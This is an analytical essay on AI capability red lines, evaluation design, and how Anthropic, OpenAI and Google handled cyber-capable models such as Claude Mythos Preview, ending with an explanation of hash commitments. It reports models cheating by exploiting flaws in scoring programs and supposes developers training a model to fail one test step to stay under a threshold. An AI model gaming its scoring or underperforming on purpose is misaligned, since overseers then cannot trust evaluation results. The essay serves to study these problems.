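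Scientists from China and the West have drawn bolder lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, they stated that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. Like "no gas", these rules ban something entirely, but they still depend on definitions. When researchers claimed that existing models had already crossed the line on self-copying, the discussion soon turned to what should count as self-replication, according to the essay on red lines.

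The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people backed in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of lines for later. Segerie, one of its organisers, agreed with critics that concrete proposals had to come next and said he had just run a workshop to rank them.

With a named test, the parties would instead choose one task in advance, such as taking over a particular practice network from the first intrusion to full control. The first model to finish it unaided would have crossed the line. The UK government's AI Security Institute already tests models on simulated attacks of this kind.

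| Line | What counts as crossing it | Who judges | Would two judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | A level of ability that OpenAI describes in words | OpenAI | In extreme cases, but "meaningful" help has no fixed size |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Significant help with known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | Anthropic | In extreme cases, but "significant" and "novel" leave room for dispute |
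| Google's critical capability levels | Enough ability to raise the risk of severe harm without safeguards | Google | Only if they also agree on how likely the harm is |
| Seoul commitments | Whatever each company defines as intolerable | Each company | Not across companies, which use different lines |
| Chinese and Western scientists' dialogues | A forbidden ability, such as self-copying without approval | No named body | In a blatant case, but not in a partial one |
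| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments have yet to decide | Governments have yet to decide | Nobody can tell until the lines exist |
| Completion of a named test | The model finishes every step under the agreed rules | An evaluator whom the parties accept | Usually, if the rules cover tools, computing time and cheating |

Capability thresholds that are easier to judge tend to be less directly tied to harm. A common worry is that a model could enable novices to make a weapon, but judges cannot easily agree on when a model has made that possible. They can agree on whether a model took over a practice network, although real networks have defenders who notice intruders and respond.

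### How the measuring rule moves the result

Even a numerical test produces a clear line only if the parties agree on how to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two different scores on the same date because it used two different "harnesses". A harness is the software that passes information to the model and manages what it remembers from earlier steps. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness for all companies' models and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

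Astra would have scored both above and below a 90% threshold on the same day. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, which is reasonable, because a comparison should hold everything else constant. For a dangerous capability, the higher figure would matter more, since an attacker will use whatever software gets the most out of the model. A threshold therefore has to specify either a fixed harness or the best one anyone can find, and a developer who wants to stay below the threshold will prefer the fixed one.

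METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, varied even more. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the model's chance of success follows a curve of roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when the task length t equals the horizon h. METR put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it earns a pass without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Counting these attempts as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures.

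The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If the parties had drawn their line at a 40-hour working week, whether Sol had crossed it would have depended on how cheating was scored. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the two larger figures should carry little weight. They still show how much can depend on a rule that the parties might have left out of their agreement. Scoring a cheat as a failure also hides the model's ability to find and exploit a flaw in a scoring program, a skill that matters for cybersecurity.

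Both problems would also arise in a test of a dangerous capability, which neither of these tests measures directly. For a simulated cyberattack, evaluators would have to choose a harness and decide what to do if the model reached the target by breaking the simulation instead of the network.

### Capability without an edge

These examples support the more basic objection that the sharp line people want does not exist. METR's formula has no special point. The horizon is 11 hours or 71 hours only because METR chose a success rate of 50%. With β equal to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

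Computing time also makes the line less clear, because whether a model "can" carry out an attack depends on how many attempts the attacker can pay for before the defender notices. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, that chance is about 18% for ten attempts and about 87% for a hundred.

Tools have a similar effect. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, gave GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, tools for finding software flaws. It scored 71% on a test of one common type of flaw, whereas an older model had scored 2% in the original study. Part of the gain came from the newer model and part from the tools, so nobody could infer the model's own ability from the 71% alone.

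A commenter on the red-lines essay concluded that, as capabilities grow smoothly, there will probably be no legible red lines by default. The essay is more pessimistic, arguing that developers have already passed most of the plausible lines, and that each time people argued about definitions while companies kept releasing models. One example is self-copying. Another is independent action online, which early proposals treated as off limits and companies now sell as a product.

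*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists further differences between the two technologies: AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

### A convention instead of a natural boundary

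A line needs to be conspicuous to everyone involved, and Schelling's work suggests that people can make one conspicuous by choosing it. The 38th parallel served as a boundary in Korea although it had no military value of its own. In Schelling's experiments, people who had to choose the same letter without conferring settled on the one somebody had already mentioned, even if it favoured one player.

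In the 1950s, US leaders disputed the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that it should "break down this false distinction", according to Harvard's Weatherhead Center (2006). Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture that President Eisenhower said in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The distinction survived both men's efforts. In the same lecture, Schelling observed that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist in people's minds and not on paper that someone can tear up.

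Krepon's *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo* quotes Schelling on two ways of defending the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Some people took it as an axiom that nuclear weapons were different. Others reasoned from bright lines and slippery slopes, and compared the first small nuclear weapon to a recovering alcoholic's "one little drink". The second argument works even if the smallest nuclear bomb does no more damage than a large conventional one.

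This answers the claim that a line must be natural, but it doesn't show that AI has a conspicuous one. Governments in 1953 knew what a nuclear weapon was. With AI, somebody would have to name the test, publicise it and persuade others to treat it as the line. Schelling thought that one side could do much of this alone, because a proposal that everyone has heard can become the meeting point by default if it has no rival. AI already has several competing proposals, and each new framework makes it harder for any one to stand out. Schelling also noted that a party who dislikes the obvious outcome can create confusion by introducing more definitions. A developer whose model was about to cross a line would have a reason to do that.

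A written agreement can use numbers that the parties would never have settled on tacitly. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction would be useless as law, because courts could establish a breach only after the event. It calls for thresholds as precise as those in nuclear control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

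The two weights are the inspectors' "significant quantities", and the missile figure comes from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, so the essay is not quite right to attribute these figures to treaties that ban what lies beyond them. The correction helps the argument, though, because nothing physical changes at 300 kilometres. Officials have used the number for decades because an institution adopted it and others built their procedures around it. The same lawyer warns that companies will exploit any gap, as multinationals do when they legally avoid tax. A developer facing a 30-step test could stop its model at step 29, or train it to fail one step.

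Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines the essay criticised, proposed a different kind of line in the comments, defined by what developers do, such as how much computing power they use or which tests they run. A company would cross it by acting, not merely by owning a capable model. The ban on nuclear tests works this way. But for AI, such a line would leave the original question open, because a company could obey every rule and still hold a model with a capability that nobody had marked.

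Von Wendt also thought that ignoring or redrawing a red line at least sends a signal. The essay's author disagreed, arguing that every line people draw and then ignore weakens the next one. The author's argument is more convincing when it comes to marking. A line coordinates people only while they expect each other to react when it is crossed, and they will stop expecting that after enough crossings without a reaction.

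### Harder tests, agreed in advance

Most tests of dangerous capabilities have been easier than causing the harm they stand for, so a pass proves little about whether a model could help cause it. In 2024 the UK institute gave models biology questions that people could not answer with a quick web search, and the models did as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question. Sceptics could reply that answering questions is not laboratory work. FutureHouse, a research organisation, then tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The models did far worse than PhD researchers, but the researchers could use tools and the models could not. Even if the models had passed, sceptics could still have said that a novice would not know what to ask or how to handle a pipette.

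A model that fails an easy test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but when a model passes, testers write a harder test and the debate shifts to that one. Some researchers therefore want to decide first which result would convince even a sceptic that a company should bear a large cost. They would agree on that test before any model can pass it, while nobody knows which company's model will pass.

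One proposed test for biological weapons is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have guidance from an AI model, and half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory and perhaps three months, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills alone. If many more people succeeded with the model than without it, few experts could dismiss the result. If both groups succeeded equally often, the trial would have revealed a danger that the model had not caused.

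Such a trial with 100 participants would cost $5 million in grants alone, plus the cost of the laboratory and supervisors. It also raises ethical problems, since the organisers would be teaching people something close to a dangerous skill, and outside experts might have to carry out the riskiest steps. Developers now replace their models within months, so the model tested might be superseded before the results were ready. The parties would also have to agree on who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a success rate of 5% is alarming or only a rate of 50%. OpenAI ran into this last problem with a written biology test. It treated an expert's mark of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, but its researchers admitted that they chose the number fairly arbitrarily.

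A hard test also gives warning late, because a model might give real help to a skilled terrorist long before it could take a beginner through the whole process. A series of increasingly difficult tests would give earlier warning, but the parties would then have to agree on which test, once passed, required a response.

Testing is much easier in cybersecurity. Evaluators need no human volunteers, and they can reset a practice network to run the test again the same day or repeat it on each new model. They can also make the test more realistic by adding defenders who respond to the attack. An agreement on such a test would have to specify the network, the information the model is given at the start, its tools and harness, its computing budget, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. Developers could train their models on the network if they knew its details, so evaluators would need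 to publish the rules but keep the network secret until the test.

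## What happened when companies announced models and withheld them?

Without an agreed test, a developer that thinks its model is dangerous has usually said so, published some results and withheld the model. OpenAI did this in 2019, and the harm it feared never appeared. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders soon confirmed much of what it claimed, because some of them had access to the model. By November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were handling models with strong hacking skills in much the same way.

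### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. Some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions, and in November it released the full model. The feared harms had not occurred, probably in part because similar models were available by then.

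Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had been very useful, because the work was "very easily replicable", but she thought it might set a precedent. It didn't for seven years, and developers settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Meta went further and let people download its LLaMA models. Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the US Congress as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

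### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the program's developers do not yet know about.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this, and said the skill came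 with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others. Participants were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

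The aim was to give defenders a head start. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that probes models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering the public anything as strong as Mythos Preview. Graham also said the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available.

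### The evidence Anthropic offered

The figure reporters repeated most came from a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write exploits for the flaws in the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

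Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that none of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits would have let a website take over a user's computer, because Anthropic tested only one of the browser's layers of defence. Most of the exploits relied on the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed those, the model generally made only partial progress. The result is still strong evidence of a difference between the two models, because on the same task Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and the other model less than 1%.

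In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

The claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities was harder to check. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. It did publish hashes, codes that would later let it prove what it had already found. It also hired security contractors to check reports by hand. In the 198 reports they had reviewed, their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% and was within one level in 98%. Anthropic said that if those rates held, it had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

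Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that such a large claim rested on only 198 reviews. How Anthropic chose the reports is a bigger problem than how few there were. If the reports had been picked at random, the standard error of the 89% figure would be √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 85% and 93%. But Anthropic sorted the reports first and sent the contractors the most severe ones, whose ratings may have been more reliable than the rest.

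The figure also leaves out how often the model raised a false alarm. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie made this point in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and compared the published findings to a "highlight reel". If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. Anthropic could partly answer this concern because it concentrated on memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm, and because Mozilla had accepted as genuine all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported to it earlier. That is reassuring about memory errors, but other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm.

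### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

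The institute had also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

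Mythos Preview was on average moderately better than a model already on public sale, but the number of attacks it completed was unprecedented. This result was conspicuous enough to serve as a threshold, but developers and governments had not agreed beforehand that it would matter, so it triggered no agreed response.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once given access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing might get better results.

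In May the institute tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which the Glasswing partners had also received. It finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With so few attempts, a gap of at least three successes would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. Luck is a less likely explanation for that result, because no model had completed the attack before.

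By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also reached the end of the corporate attack in its best attempt. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, had ten experts examine Mythos Preview and called it a major advance. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when given more time.

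Later that month Anthropic published results from ExploitBench, a test by academic researchers that uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in the software that runs website code in Chrome. Unlike the Firefox test, it kept an important defence switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of the flaws, and that no other model run with the same software around it built any. A complete exploit here gave control roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab. Anthropic ran its own models on the test but gave the full transcripts to the researchers, who verified the results. This is better evidence than the Firefox figure because outsiders designed the task and a program scored it.

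### Could cheaper models do the same?

Some sceptics accepted that Mythos Preview was good but denied that it was much better than models already available to the public. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype* noted that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 zero-days. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. That is a fair reading of the CyberGym scores, although Mythos Preview failed about half as often, but it doesn't explain the much wider gaps between the models in writing exploits.

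AISLE, which sells AI security tools, produced the sceptics' most widely cited evidence. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when AISLE gave them the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. All eight that AISLE tested spotted a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery.

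But the models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. A reader of Newport's essay quoted Fort's caveat that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a request to find a vulnerability. According to a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, AISLE's models flagged the flaw in all 18 trials but also raised a false alarm in 12 out of 18.

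Those rates would make a search through a whole program almost useless. Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces of code and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that flags every faulty piece and two-thirds of the sound ones will flag 1 + (2/3 × 999) = 667 pieces. Only one of those warnings will be genuine, and somebody will have to check them all.

Fort answered that a well-designed system narrows down the code before passing it to the model to judge. He also distinguished the experiment with small models from AISLE's product. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he said AISLE had found six confirmed zero-days in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Mythos Preview had scanned the same code and found one. This is a real result on a hard target, but nobody can use it to rank the two systems without knowing how much time and money went into each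 search.

Niels Provos, a security engineer, made a stronger case. He had written the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw, according to Wilson in *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models*. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Provos reported that he had reproduced Anthropic's findings with Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. His software, which managed the search automatically, also found new zero-days that could not have come from Anthropic's announcement. He concluded that the ability came from the software that organises the work, not just from the most advanced models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reproduced some findings cleanly, but not all, with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

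These experiments mostly concern finding flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and an exploit to a lockpick that opens it. Anthropic reported working exploits by Mythos Preview that gave an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine, contrary to Tom's Hardware's claim that the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. In independent and academic tests, the model's lead was also largest in writing exploits unaided.

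The announcement drew attention to two abilities. Public models could probably already find many serious flaws when run with the right supporting software, though few people had noticed. The ability to turn flaws into working attacks reliably and without human help was much newer.

### Why withholding a model proves little

In the economic theory of signalling, an action can reveal a hidden quality only if it is harder for those who lack that quality. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as the degree is harder for less able workers to get.

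Suppose that a company gains b if investors and officials believe it has a very powerful model. Announcing and withholding the model costs c₁ if the company really has it and c₀ if it doesn't. The announcement separates honest companies from bluffers only if

c₁ < b < c₀

Withholding a model, on its own, costs an honest company more than a bluffing one. The honest company gives up sales, but the bluffer has nothing to sell, so c₀ is zero and the condition fails.

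Outside checks raise the expected loss from bluffing. If a bluffer has a probability q of being exposed and would then lose L through reputational damage, lawsuits and lost customers, its expected loss is qL. Bluffing is no longer worthwhile when qL is greater than b, the value of being believed. If b is 10 units and L is 50, bluffing breaks even at a 20% chance of exposure. About 50 organisations used Mythos Preview, including Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, so the chance of hiding a model that didn't work was close to zero.

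The partners could more easily confirm that the model was good than that it was too dangerous to sell. They also received free usage and an early chance to protect their products, so they had little reason to complain about the restrictions. The UK institute was not a customer, and it published its failed attempts to elicit an ability as well as its successful ones, so its results deserve more weight than the partners' praise.

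Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Understanding AI noted that the company was short of computing power and that its revenue had doubled in less than two months. According to a leaked draft of the announcement, the model was very expensive to run. Keeping the model away from most rivals could also protect a lead, since competitors had copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months of its release. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic mainly wants to sell to large firms and governments, which could still buy access.

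If these reasons would have led Anthropic to restrict the model anyway, it gave up little by doing so, and the restriction is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The test results are still just as reliable. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz" and that Anthropic's caution was probably warranted. Both can be true, and the evidence for caution comes from the tests.

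### What an announcement costs

An announcement reveals less than a release would, because competitors cannot study the model's answers, but it can still encourage them to spend more on the same goal by proving that it is achievable. This effect was probably small in April 2026. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar restricted model, and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber by 17 April.

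Thieves also learn from an announcement which company is worth attacking. They might steal the model or try to copy its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models. OpenAI did not link these attempts to any particular announcement. Restricting access makes distillation harder, because a company can watch a few dozen customers more closely than millions.

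Those with access to a withheld model gain an advantage over everyone else. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to give access first to the makers of widely used software, but objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They worried most about hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. Mythos Preview might do worse on these because its training data included less code like theirs, but an attacker who knew the field could compensate for that. Access also differed between countries. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was denying access to China and apparently the European Union, whereas OpenAI had at least approached the EU about early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

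If Anthropic had said nothing, software makers would not have known to prepare, while Anthropic and perhaps a few rivals had the ability in private. Graham gave this as the reason for speaking publicly.

### Did a practice form?

After April, OpenAI and Google repeatedly announced models with strong cyber skills and offered them first to selected customers.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it first | What followed |
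|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | February 2019 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Public release after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Public release of later Claude models with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Approved security customers | Access for all customers in OpenAI's top security tier in November |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Trusted testers, for its strongest cyber abilities | Wider release with safeguards |
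| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Vetted defenders | Release to paying users after two weeks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | A few approved security customers | Access for the rest of the top tier promised within weeks |

OpenAI's restricted models are versions of its public ones, with extra security training and fewer refusals. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it on, answered 1.5%. As with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public version's refusals revealed little about the restricted one. OpenAI had first given Sol to only a few vetted users, at the US government's request (Mascellino, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, 2026).

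OpenAI came closest to marking a threshold with Astra. Anthropic's April announcement had compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model and with skilled humans. OpenAI instead judged Astra against the Critical level in a framework it had first published in 2023. It warned the public in August that Astra might have reached that level, and confirmed in September that it had. People outside the company could therefore connect the announcement to an existing threshold. But OpenAI had defined the level, run the tests and judged the result, and the other developers had not promised to do anything if Astra reached it.

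Google had also restricted a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. Two of its security leaders, quoted in Quartz (2026), said this was to give "frontline defenders a head start". On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, through which governments and trusted partners could use Google's strongest cyber tools. Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and offered it first to defenders in that programme.

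Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", The Standard reported. Google gave the defenders a version without cyber guardrails and let the US government test the model early. It also said it would strengthen its safeguards before a broad release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but hardly long enough for hospitals and small software makers to prepare. Google had said from the start that paying customers would come next, so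 this was closer to a staggered product launch than to keeping a dangerous model off the market.

On 6 October Anthropic made its own arrangement permanent by expanding its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and moving the Glasswing members into one of them. Security professionals could now apply to use the company's strongest models, including future ones, with fewer of their requests blocked.

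In the latest of these releases, on 5 November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers and rated it Critical. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that it was the company's fourth cyber model of the year. OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to write exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also found 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification is better evidence than a rating from contractors hired by the developer.

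Three leading developers now announce a model, give it to vetted defenders and then widen access. This practice is not yet a norm in the full sense, because nobody knows whether a company that skipped these steps would face consequences. It has also suited the companies' commercial interests so far. Shao cites a forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026 to $51.3 billion, and describes security as an important way for OpenAI to win more business customers. A company that sells restricted access still earns money from the model. The practice would face a harder test if a developer had to give up most of a model's revenue, or if a rival released an equally strong model without restrictions.

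Developers of open-weight models cannot follow this approach in the same way, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards once it is published. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on OpenAI's lower access tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

The practice also depends on outsiders being able to use the model. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, it did not offer it to customers or to the Glasswing partners. No partners could therefore use Model 2 to find flaws and report what it had done, though Anthropic's account may well have been accurate.

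## What can published hashes and checkable outputs prove?

A developer can give outsiders something to check without letting them use its model. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that lets others confirm that a secret document hasn't changed when the developer later reveals it. It can also publish work the model produced, such as a mathematical proof, which readers can check regardless of who wrote it. Either can show that the developer had a particular result by a particular date, but not whether the model had help or how often it failed first.

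### How a commitment works

Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Computing a hash is fast, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one. Suppose a company has tested a model and wants to commit to the result, a document m, without revealing it yet.

1. The company picks a long random number r and computes c = H(r, m), where H is a public hash function.
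2. It publishes c and keeps r and m secret.
3. When it no longer needs secrecy, it publishes r and m.
4. Anyone can now compute H(r, m) and compare the answer with c. If the two match, the company had m when it published c.

A commitment is binding if the company cannot open it as a different document. It must be infeasible to find two pairs (r, m) and (r′, m′), with m ≠ m′, for which H(r, m) = H(r′, m′). The hash function therefore has to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Because a cheating company writes both documents, it isn't enough that nobody can match one given hash. The company could write that the model passed in one document and that it failed in the other, then vary the wording of both until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other. For a hash of n bits, this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts.

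A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about m. If the company flips a coin to choose which of two documents to commit to, an observer who knows both documents and sees c should be able to guess the choice correctly only about half the time. Preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an input, doesn't guarantee hiding, because some documents are easy to guess. If m is the word "passed" or "failed" and the company publishes H(m), a rival can hash both words and see which one matches.

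The random value r prevents that. If r is 256 bits long, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r for each word. Hiding also requires the hash to look random to anyone who doesn't know r. Cryptographers believe this is true of modern functions such as SHA-3.

### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes of reports and working exploits instead of details about the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The reports and exploits covered web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a smartphone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer.

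The hashes use the 224-bit version of SHA-3. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were relying on its preimage resistance, and that "for similar reasons" they could not swap in another document later, but that second guarantee comes from collision resistance. The error makes no practical difference, because finding a collision would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make. They also described hashing only the documents, with no random value added. This is safe enough for a long technical report that nobody could guess word for word, but would be unsafe for a one-line test result.

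Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August. It gave no reporting dates for the fifteen, so outsiders could not work out when each document was due.

As of 17 July, Anthropic had opened none of the sealed reports, so outsiders had no documents to check against the hashes. This did not necessarily break the promise. But one of the reports was about a cryptography flaw that became public on the morning of the announcement, and that report was still sealed 101 days later.

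### What a matching hash leaves open

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues conceded that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Until a company reveals the document behind a hash, outsiders have only its word and the knowledge that it will look dishonest if it never does. A deadline makes the promise more serious because people know when to start asking for the document.

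Once the company opens the file, security researchers can run the exploit on the old version of the program and see whether it works. They can't tell from the file how much of the work the model did, because a finished exploit would look the same however much a person had helped. Anthropic said that the model built the first stage of several browser exploits by itself, and that its staff then worked with the model to make them more severe. In one case, this produced a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system.

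A reader also can't tell from the file how many attempts failed. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic deserves credit for giving both figures, since a company that wanted to impress investors could have published only the smaller one.

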